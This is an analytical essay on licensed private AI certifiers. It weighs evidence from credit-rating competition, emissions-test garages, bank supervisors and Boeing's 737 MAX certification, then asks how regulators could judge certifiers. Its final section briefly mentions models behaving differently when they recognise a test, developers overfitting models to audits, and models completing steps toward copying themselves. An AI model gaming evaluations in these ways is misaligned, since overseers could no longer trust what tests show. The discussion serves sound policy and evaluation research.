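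Users who know that a certifier is friendly to a sponsor will discount its endorsement. A sponsor with an attractive proposal can still persuade them with a friendly certifier, but a sponsor with a doubtful proposal needs a more sceptical one. Shopping for a certifier therefore need not make certificates uninformative, because users can infer something about the product from the sponsor's choice. Lerner and Tirole even find cases in which regulating that choice achieves nothing or makes society worse off.

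They also find that a sponsor with a limited range of certifiers must make more concessions to users than it would like. This offers some support for licensing, because if a government refuses to license the certifiers friendliest to developers, a developer may have to accept safety measures it could otherwise avoid.

The argument that users will discipline certifiers is weaker for AI safety. A business buying an AI model may not know which IVOs are lenient, particularly when the tests are technical and partly secret. It may also not care, because if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. They cannot protect themselves as users do in Lerner and Tirole's model, by refusing to adopt a badly certified product.

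### Fitch's growth in credit ratings

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third, Fitch, expanded from the late 1990s, partly by merging with or buying other agencies. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's expansion to study competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air and water transport.

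Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings became less useful. They rose, they explained less of the variation in bonds' market yields, and S&P's became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was small, companies with low, speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

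Selection is not a good explanation for the higher ratings. S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95 per cent of the bonds that Fitch rated, so companies were not using Fitch to avoid an unwelcome opinion. Some companies did have a reason to want a third rating. Until July 2005, an influential bond index used the lower of the S&P and Moody's ratings. It then switched to the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so a good rating from Fitch could lift a bond out of the junk category when the other two disagreed about whether it was junk. But that does not explain why S&P and Moody's raised their own ratings.

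The results are more consistent with competitive pressure. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations, because it reduced the profits they could expect from a good one. Defaults are infrequent and may come years after a rating, so a decline in accuracy is hard to notice.

The main doubt is whether Fitch's growth caused the change. For instance, Fitch might have expanded in industries where default was becoming harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default as well in those industries as elsewhere, which counts against this explanation. They also controlled for lasting differences between industries and for trends over time. In another test, they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its 1995 share, which later events could not have influenced.

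Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but they controlled differently for other industry characteristics that might have affected both the share and the ratings. With these controls, they found no link between Fitch's growth and inflated ratings, which supports the view that agencies would not sacrifice their reputations for market share.

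The disagreement is hard to settle because Fitch's presence across industries was not random. Becker and Milbourn's forecast is a good test only if industries where Fitch began small would otherwise have developed like those where it began large. Together, the two papers leave the Fitch case unresolved, so it is weak evidence for either side of the debate about AI certifiers.

### Car emissions tests in New York

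The evidence for a race to the bottom is stronger in vehicle inspection. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. New garages were more likely to be lenient than established ones.

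A garage that gives a customer's car an easy pass on its emissions test may keep that customer's repair business, which Bennett and colleagues value at thousands of dollars a year. Earlier research they cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. One common method is to test a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

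A change in testing technology helped to distinguish leniency from real differences between cars. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can easily manipulate. From 2004, newer cars took a test that read data from the car's computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate. If garages facing more competition just had cleaner cars to test, the type of test should have mattered much less.

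An AI safety assessment resembles the tailpipe test more than the computer reading, because the certifier decides which attacks to try, how long to persist and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each decision leaves room for leniency. The FRONTIER Act could reduce that leeway if the Under Secretary's regulations specified some tests precisely, though this would make assessments somewhat less flexible.

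The New York market differs from the proposed AI market in several ways. It has thousands of garages, whereas a government might license five or ten AI certifiers, and its drivers have no interest in a more accurate test. The study's conclusion about new entrants is also limited to markets with restricted prices, where a newcomer cannot attract customers with a discount. AI certifiers could compete on price, which might relieve some of the pressure to be lenient. But a developer that stands to lose billions from a delayed release would still value a favourable report more than a discount on the certifier's fee.

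Some American states inspect vehicles without relying on competing private garages. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, found that 27 states used such garages, while 11 ran their own test stations, one combined the two and one licensed a private monopoly.

### Rivals that raised standards

A new certifier can also succeed by being strict. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied S&P's entry into rating insurance companies. They argue that a monopoly agency gives companies of different quality the same grade, which creates an opportunity for a new agency to enter.

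If the established agency gives an A to every insurer with a 0.5 to 1.5 per cent chance of default, customers will assume that an A means a risk of about 1 per cent. An insurer whose true risk is 0.6 per cent gets no credit for its extra safety, so it has a reason to pay for a second rating from an agency that gives an A only below 0.8 per cent. Doherty and colleagues found this pattern, with the newcomer setting stricter standards and targeting the better-than-average companies within each of its rival's grades.

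The best case for competing AI certifiers is probably that a careful developer might pay for a demanding certificate to distinguish itself from a company that had barely met the legal minimum. It would do so only if customers could tell the two certificates apart and valued the difference. Other developers could keep the easier certificate, so a stricter certifier entering the market would give the public better information without raising the minimum standard.

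S&P also arrived with a name that customers already knew, whereas a new garage in New York has no established name. This may explain why newcomers behaved so differently in the two markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* points to a similar difference between entrants. From 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings of governments were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have used relatively lenient ratings to expand, but stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. The effect of competition on standards therefore depended on who the competitor was and how closely regulators were watching.

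Agencies that rate private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other nonbank lenders, now face the same suspicion. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports criticism that the smaller agencies may understate the risk to insurers that invest in these loans. So far this is an allegation about new entrants rather than a measured effect.

A rival can improve its competitors' work even if it takes none of their clients. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. After Egan-Jones started covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more closely to changes in credit risk, and S&P's rating changes carried more information. S&P was still paid by the companies it rated. Its ratings probably improved because investors could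 now compare them with those of an agency that had no need to please the company.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers also volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company. The increase was larger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and where managers had a stronger incentive to hide bad news.

Xia compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began covering a company, which is more convincing than comparing different companies. But Egan-Jones presumably chose when to start covering each company, and it may have started when investors were already paying more attention. That attention could also have contributed to the improvement in S&P's ratings.

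Payment by investors does not guarantee stricter or more accurate ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. A rival with different incentives can therefore be a useful check even if its own work is not the best.

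Investor-paid agencies struggle to cover their costs, which limits how much discipline they can provide. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but does not dominate, partly because some investors free-ride on information others paid for. Bongaerts also finds that its ratings can reduce total welfare, because both agencies spend money gathering much the same information. Duplicated work may be easier to justify for AI, because a certifier's mistake could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

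### What competition needs in order to help

These cases suggest that competition raises standards when the people who rely on a certificate can see how good the certifier's work is, when they choose or pay the certifier, and when the certifier would be badly hurt by losing its reputation. Competition can help even if one of these conditions is missing. Corporate bond investors did not pay S&P, but they could compare its ratings with those of an agency they did pay. In New York's emissions tests, all three conditions were weak. The public could not see which garages were lenient, the drivers who chose the garages wanted a pass, and a new garage had little reputation to lose.

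Users of frontier AI can only partly judge the quality of a certifier's work. Once a model is public, outside researchers can attack its safeguards and may find a weakness the certifier missed. They cannot do this with models that a company uses only internally, and very rare disasters provide no track record by which to judge certifiers. Competition is therefore more promising for common failures than for the catastrophic risks covered by the FRONTIER Act.

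Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses the certifier, not the people who rely on the certificate. Large business customers or insurers could insist on certifiers they trust, which would bring the market closer to Lerner and Tirole's model. But a legal requirement can also make buyers less inclined to look into what a certificate is worth. Bolton and colleagues point out that rules which let fund managers buy only highly rated investments may encourage them to take ratings at face value. A company that needs an AI certificate to satisfy its lawyers may likewise prefer whichever one is easiest to get.

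Reputation is the most uncertain of the three. The FRONTIER Act adds the threat of losing a licence, but this deters leniency only if the certifier expects good profits from keeping the licence, and strong price competition reduces those profits. Hadfield and Clark want rivals to keep prices down, but on Becker and Milbourn's explanation of the Fitch result, falling profits weaken a certifier's reason to be honest. A licensing agency could give certifiers more to lose by issuing fewer licences, but this would reduce choice and raise fees.

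Certifiers might also avoid direct rivalry by specialising, as Ball expects. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by moving into niches. But if only one AI certifier specialised in biological risks, a developer that wanted a different opinion would have no alternative, and the certifier would face less of the pressure to work quickly and cheaply that was supposed to justify having a market.

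On balance, competition for developers' business is more likely to lower than to raise standards for catastrophic risks, because developers choose their certifier and hardly anyone else can judge the certification. Competition from an examiner that doesn't need developers' business is more promising. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already come close to this role, but a bond rater like Egan-Jones can do much of its work from published accounts, whereas METR needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. An independent examiner would need a legal right to test the same version of the model as a hired certifier, and to publish its findings alongside the certifier's, to exert the pressure that Egan-Jones seems to have put on S&P.

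## Capture of certifiers, of the licensing agency and of public regulators

A certifier that becomes too lenient should lose its licence. This safeguard fails if developers also influence the agency that issues the licences or the standard that certifiers apply. Giving the work to a public agency would not remove the danger, because companies have captured public regulators as well. A fair comparison sets private certifiers against public regulators as they are, with small budgets and under political pressure.

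### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries "as a rule" obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Companies usually gain more from rules that keep rivals out, hold back substitutes or fix prices than from government cash, which newcomers would enter the industry to share. When he wrote, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

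Voters put up with such rules because each rule costs them little. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each American, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. The oil companies had far more at stake, and an industry in that position can offer politicians votes, campaign money and staff in return.

Stigler tested the theory on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways specialised in long hauls, on which trucks could not yet compete. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though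 all nine were in the direction he expected.

An essay in ProMarket objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" claims too much. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his influential article.

Stigler wanted to reform captured commissions by changing their political support and rewarding their members "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". He saw no point in preaching to the members. Under client-pays, by contrast, a certifier's income comes from the companies it examines.

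### How capture works and where it can happen

Later writers distinguish several ways a company can win over a regulator. The most obvious is money, which can go to a politician's campaign or to an agency funded by fees. Another is the prospect of a job, because an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it.

A regulator may also depend on companies for its information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) warned that companies can also submit so much technical material that hardly anyone else has the resources to follow the argument. Finally, regulators may come to share the industry's outlook, even if nobody is corrupt. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" and argued that financial regulators adopted bankers' views partly because they respected bankers and mixed with them socially.

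According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than the government does. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance naturally ask experts, many of whom work for those companies.

In a licensed market, capture can affect the certifier, the licensing agency or the standard.

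The certifier has the most direct financial reason to please a developer. Its staff may also share the developer's outlook, particularly if they come from AI companies, as Hadfield and Clark hope they will. That experience makes them good examiners, but it may also make some of the industry's assumptions seem obvious to them.

Developers may lobby the licensing agency to tolerate lenient certifiers, and established certifiers may lobby it to keep out new ones. By Stigler's reasoning, established certifiers could campaign for expensive licence conditions in the name of quality. The agency would find these requests hard to judge if most of its information came from the certifiers.

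Developers may gain the most from capturing the standard itself, because nobody has to break a rule afterwards. If the agency defines acceptable risk too loosely, an honest certifier will approve a dangerous model and an honest back-check will confirm the approval. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for this because it allows a model's benefits to offset its catastrophic risk without specifying how to weigh one against the other.

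### Public examiners under commercial pressure

American banking and aviation regulation make it possible to separate the effects of client choice and payment from those of private ownership. Bank examiners are public officials, but banks can choose among agencies, some of which depend on bank fees. Aircraft manufacturers cannot choose another agency, but their own employees do much of the checking.

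| Arrangement | Who examines the company? | Who pays the examiner? | Can the company choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Thrift Supervision, until 2011 | Government staff | The supervised companies, through fees | Yes, by changing its type of charter |
| State and federal bank supervisors taking turns | Government staff | Partly the bank, through examination fees | It chooses its charter but not whose turn it is |
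| Delegated certification at Boeing | Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA | Boeing | It selects the employees but cannot leave the FAA |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | A licensed private body | Presumably the developer | Yes, from the licensed bodies |

A bank's charter, its legal permission to operate, largely determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. State-chartered banks are supervised by their state regulator and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

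Losing a large bank can hurt a supervisor's budget. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 per cent of its budget when Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, feared that agencies would respond with a "competition for laxity".

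### Countrywide changes its supervisor

Countrywide was the largest mortgage lender in the United States when it decided to leave the supervision of the OCC and the Federal Reserve. It said it wanted to deal with one regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006), which also reported that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets involved at $88.9 billion and reported that some people considered the new regulatory structure more tolerant.

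The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) announced on 5 March 2007 that it had approved Countrywide's application (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007). Appelbaum and Nakashima (2008) wrote in the Washington Post that Countrywide had switched regulators when it felt under pressure from its existing supervisors, and that the OTS, which depended on fees, had promised more flexible oversight of the lender's mortgage business. Bank of America bought the struggling lender in 2008, and Congress abolished the OTS in its financial reforms of 2010.

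Countrywide's switch of supervisor is good evidence that a public agency can attract business by offering lighter supervision. The evidence that the switch caused the company's collapse is weaker, because Countrywide had already made many of its risky loans and the mortgage market was failing within months. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the British bank Northern Rock also failed, although it could not choose its supervisor. Only three developed countries had more than one bank supervisor, so competition between supervisors cannot explain a crisis that spread well beyond them, though it could still have made the crisis worse in the United States.

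### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Comparing banks with different supervisors is difficult because a risky bank may seek out a lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying banks that a state and a federal supervisor took turns examining. A 1994 law fixed the rotation, usually at 12 or 18 months, so a bank could not arrange for the more lenient supervisor to examine it in a bad year.

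Both supervisors applied the same rules and rating scale, which includes measures of capital, loan quality and management. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners were more likely to raise it again. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits.

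States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure. At individual banks, a wider gap between the two supervisors' ratings also predicted serious trouble. In the 2013 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that inconsistent supervision made regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the published version they claim only that it may do so. The main sample covered state-chartered banks with assets below $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so the results may not apply to the largest banks.

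Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Concern for the local economy explained the leniency better, and local unemployment had the largest effect. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. A licensing agency for AI could be lenient for similar reasons. The FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce, which exists partly to promote American business, and California's agency belongs to a state whose economy depends heavily on technology companies. Rules against hiring former officials would not prevent leniency that arises from these economic concerns.

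Research on banks that switched supervisors is more favourable to competition. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found that supervisors seemed to specialise, so a bank that changed its strategy could do better under a different one. Switching also helped banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and discouraged change because it made their work harder.

In his 2005 article, Rosen counted 2,298 switches between the three main federal bank supervisors from 1977 to 2003. His main analysis left out the switches that followed mergers, about a third of the total. Banks' returns generally stayed the same or rose after a switch, and their risk of failure did not increase. Banks needed the new supervisor's approval to switch, which may have blocked the most reckless applicants.

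Rosen's results conflict with the later study less than they first appear to. The gains Rosen found came mainly from switches after 1991, and few American banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2003, so a bank that had become more vulnerable to a crisis could have looked safe during those years. The study by Agarwal and colleagues is the better guide to leniency because it included the 2008 crisis and its banks could not choose which regulator examined them next. Rosen's work is a reminder that banks can have innocent reasons for leaving a regulator. A decade without a disaster, though, would be just as uninformative about catastrophic AI risks.

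### Boeing and the 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017, the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as safe to fly. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

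The FAA had delegated much of the checking to a unit of Boeing employees. Business Jet Traveler reports that a congressional inquiry found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which authorised representatives did not pass on safety information. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns within Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address those concerns.

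One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing also did not give this finding to the FAA or to airlines, and no rule required it to.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. The report drew on an 18-month investigation that included five hearings, about two dozen official interviews and some 600,000 pages of records.

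Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee considered this damning, because an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice within five months. A separate team of honest inspectors applying the same rules might therefore have missed the danger too.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not end delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve the individuals who join these units at makers of large passenger aircraft. It also lets unit members contact FAA safety advisers directly and prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. For critical design features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval. Manufacturers must also disclose more safety-critical information. These changes make it easier for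 employees to report problems, although the manufacturer still pays them.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's unit because its staff would work for a separate company, and the FRONTIER Act would give it a legal right to a developer's records. But capture happened even though Boeing could not choose a different regulator. Ending a developer's choice of certifier would therefore leave much of the risk of capture if examiners still depended on the developer for information, or if the standard still relied on the developer's assumptions.

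### Whether several regulators are harder to capture

Dividing the work among several regulators might help prevent capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, models regulators who might collude with the company they oversee. A single regulator that knows everything about the company can hide a great deal in return for a favour. If two regulators each have only part of that information, each can hide less, and the government can prevent collusion at a lower cost.

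This argument supports having several regulators for each company. A regulatory market has several regulators in total, but each developer normally needs only one, and that one may see everything. Suppose that each of three certifiers independently has a 30 per cent chance of being open to a developer's influence. If the developer has to satisfy all three, the chance that it can influence every one of them is 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If it can choose one, the chance that at least one of the three is open to influence is 66 per cent.

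Having to satisfy all three protects the public less if they recruit from the same companies and share their outlook.

Several regulators can also hinder one another. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 under the supervision of both the OTS and the FDIC, the stricter of which could not make up for the other's leniency. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action.

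Before the 1994 banking law introduced the rotation, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient when the two started taking turns. Congress wanted to cut red tape, but may have lost some of the protection of always having the tougher examiner present. For AI, this is some evidence in favour of a public examiner that works alongside the hired certifier and can act alone.

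### Hadfield and Clark's reply

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might collaborate with AI companies "to cheat on government goals" and rely on the licensing agency to catch regulators that do. They add that ordinary public regulation also depends on the government's ability and willingness to act.

They also think a market could make supervision easier. An agency that licenses several regulators has several sources of data and expertise, so it doesn't have to rely on one company's account. The regulators also have an incentive to watch one another and expose any competitor that cheats to gain clients.

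Certifiers have only a limited incentive to expose a rival. A certifier could win new clients if the agency revoked a competitor's licence, but it would rarely see the confidential evidence needed to prove misconduct, and developers might hesitate to hire a certifier known for reporting others. If most certifiers were a little lenient, each would also have reason to keep quiet in case its rivals accused it in return.

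Another risk is that the licensing agency Hadfield and Clark propose, which would need public money, could be underfunded. They write that the FAA's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the crashes. Legislators might assume that private fees had solved the funding problem and cut the agency's budget, although the agency is the one part of the system that clients do not pay for.

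After a disaster, legislators might instead start dictating technical details themselves, which would weaken the private regulators' authority. Developers who expect this might cooperate less from the start. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot supply the political will to regulate the technology industry, and that a country leading in AI may be reluctant to slow down its own companies. Private regulators are therefore no substitute for a government able to resist capture.

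### How companies influence AI policy

Companies can influence regulation long before an agency chooses a certifier. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) as a means of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. They worried mainly about weak or absent regulation, and about rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

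These interviews recorded experts' perceptions before the laws and bills of 2026, so they cannot show how often companies got what they wanted. But they suggest that looking only for bribes or job offers would miss much of the companies' influence. A company that persuades legislators to treat AI safety as a problem for auditors narrows the policies they consider, even if it never speaks to an auditor.

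Ball argues that, like AI companies, teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other professions threatened by AI could try to steer a central regulator. Their influence might make the rules stricter than the public interest requires. He also doubts that technology companies usually seek regulation to keep out competitors, since they have rarely lobbied for it in recent decades. These groups might find several certifiers harder to control than one agency, but the agency that licenses them would again give the groups a single target.

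### Who supports the measures of 2026

SB 813 began with its sponsor, Fathom. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. Fathom says on its website that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies, but it does not name the donors in that statement. The ban on corporate donations does not rule out individual donors who own shares in AI companies or work for them, whereas METR expressly refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies.

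The list of supporters does not suggest that the industry wrote the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's January analysis, *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), lists Fathom and 21 individuals in favour. Nine organisations opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives and sufficient safeguards. But industry groups can weaken a bill they oppose, and the version that became law in September no longer had the dedicated commission or the fees for supervising certifiers. The changes alone do not show who persuaded legislators to make them.

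OpenAI and Anthropic both supported third-party audits in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic's Clark had gone further by co-writing an argument for compulsory private regulators, though an academic article does not commit the company. He first published the idea in 2019, well before Congress was considering such a law, so it is harder to dismiss as a response to political pressure.

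A company might sincerely want outside scrutiny but prefer a law to a voluntary audit, because the law would impose the same cost on its rivals. A company hoping for weak regulation might also support audits, especially if it could choose the auditor and the federal law replaced stricter state laws. The usual suspicion that large companies support regulation to burden start-ups applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because only very large developers would have to hire an IVO.

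A company's support for an audit law is useful evidence that it wants scrutiny only if companies that want scrutiny are much more likely to support the law than those that want weak rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second would endorse the law. An endorsement would then be weak evidence, because the first group is only slightly more likely to give one, by a ratio of 9 to 8. If the law had stricter terms that 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would accept, companies that want scrutiny would be three times as likely to endorse it.

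The most revealing evidence is therefore whether a company supports terms that reduce its own control, such as assigned certifiers, compulsory corrections and unannounced back-checks. Its private lobbying on conflict-of-interest rules would reveal more than a public statement in favour of audits. OpenAI could also act without waiting for Congress, by letting its outside assessors publish findings without its written approval. Anthropic and the other developers could give up their power to withdraw unnoticed from studies such as METR's.

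Trahan's proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act would also test whether large developers really want scrutiny, because it would leave stricter state laws in force and so remove one of the bill's main benefits to them. A company that endorsed this version and lobbied for it in private would give much stronger evidence that it wants scrutiny than OpenAI gave in September. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company can welcome strict audits and still object to following different rules in every state.

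## Whether a government can tell a good certifier from a bad one

Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to keep a certifier's quality fixed because the licensing agency can check results, such as the accident rates of self-driving cars. AI catastrophes are too rare for their rate to be a useful check, so the agency would need another way to judge certifiers.

### What a clean record proves

Road accidents are frequent enough that the agency can compare regulators by counting them. Suppose the cars under one regulator have 200 crashes in a year, and the cars under another have 300 over the same distance. The standard error of the difference is about 22 crashes (the square root of 200 + 300), so a gap of 100 is very unlikely to be chance. After one year, the agency would know which regulator to investigate. It would still have to find out whether that regulator was to blame, since its clients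 might drive on worse roads.

With catastrophes, the agency will probably have nothing to count. Suppose each developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of a clean record over n developer-years (one developer operating for one year is one developer-year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

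(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is a little too high when n is small, so the table gives exact values.

| Clean record | Developer-years | Highest plausible risk per developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| One developer for 10 years | 10 | 26% |
| Two developers for 10 years | 20 | 14% |
| Five developers for 10 years | 50 | 6% |
| Five developers for 60 years | 300 | 1% |
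| Five developers for 600 years | 3,000 | 0.1% |

If each of five developers had a 6 per cent annual risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 26 per cent. Ten years without one would not rule out a risk that high.

A single certifier's record is even weaker evidence. Suppose each client of a good certifier has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and each client of a bad one has a 1 per cent chance. If each certifier has two clients for ten years, the good one has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record and the bad one 82 per cent. An agency that initially thought a certifier equally likely to be good or bad would, after ten clean years, still put the chance that it was bad at about 45 per cent.

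The calculation understates the problem because it assumes that the risk stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, so most of a ten-year record would describe systems that nobody uses any more. A clean record may also mean only that no capable terrorist has yet tried to use the model.

### Substitutes for counting disasters

Test results are much more plentiful, because a certifier can attack a model's safeguards thousands of times and show the agency the log. But the rule of three applies here too. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, someone who automated 10,000 attempts could expect ten successes. The upper limit also holds only for attacks like the ones the certifier tried.

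Evaluators are cautious about what tests can prove. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence, that developers may end up "overfitting to audits" (tuning a model to pass them without making it safer in general), and that tests of behaviour do not guarantee safety. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as Britain's AI Security Institute warned in 2026 about its simulated cyberattack exercise with GPT-6 Astra. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, because a failure shows that the model can do the dangerous thing, while a model may pass only because the examiner did not ask in the right way.

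Incident reports come from real use, which avoids the problem of artificial tests, but they depend on how hard a company looks for incidents and how honestly it reports them. Suppose one certifier's clients have 20 serious incidents and report 90 per cent of them, while another's have 40 and report 25 per cent. The agency receives 18 reports about the first group and 10 about the second, so the worse certifier looks better. If the agency revokes licences on this basis, certifiers will learn to discourage reporting.

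Near misses are more common than disasters, so the agency could learn from them sooner. In an early example, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude and found that they could not carry out a whole plan to copy themselves but completed many of the steps. The agency could track how many of these steps each new model completes and whether its certifier had noticed. But nobody knows how the number of completed steps relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Models that complete nine steps out of ten might stay at that level for years or complete all ten in the next version.

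A certifier may also become good at finding minor faults but remain poor at finding dangerous ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets mathematically, and its revised journal version (Bova and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem. If examinations deter unsafe behaviour, serious incidents become rare, and the agency will start judging certifiers by how well they spot smaller lapses. That works only if the methods that find small lapses also find the large risks.

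Back-checks measure the certifier more directly. In Gujarat they worked because two teams could sample the same chimney. For AI, the agency could have a second examiner test the same model and compare its list of weaknesses with the certifier's. If the second examiner finds ten weaknesses and the certifier had already reported six of them, the certifier's detection rate is roughly 60 per cent. This estimate assumes that the two examiners work independently, and it will be too high if they share blind spots.

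An agency could plant faults itself instead of relying on a second opinion. It could train a dangerous behaviour into a test model, hide it and see whether the certifier finds it. Suppose a good certifier finds 90 per cent of planted faults and a bad one finds 60 per cent. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the good certifier would pass about 96 per cent of the time and the bad one about 5 per cent. The agency would learn more from a few weeks of such tests than from decades without a catastrophe. But it can plant only the kinds of fault it knows how to create. A certifier that recognises the test may also try harder than it does for a paying client, so the tests measure skill better than honesty.

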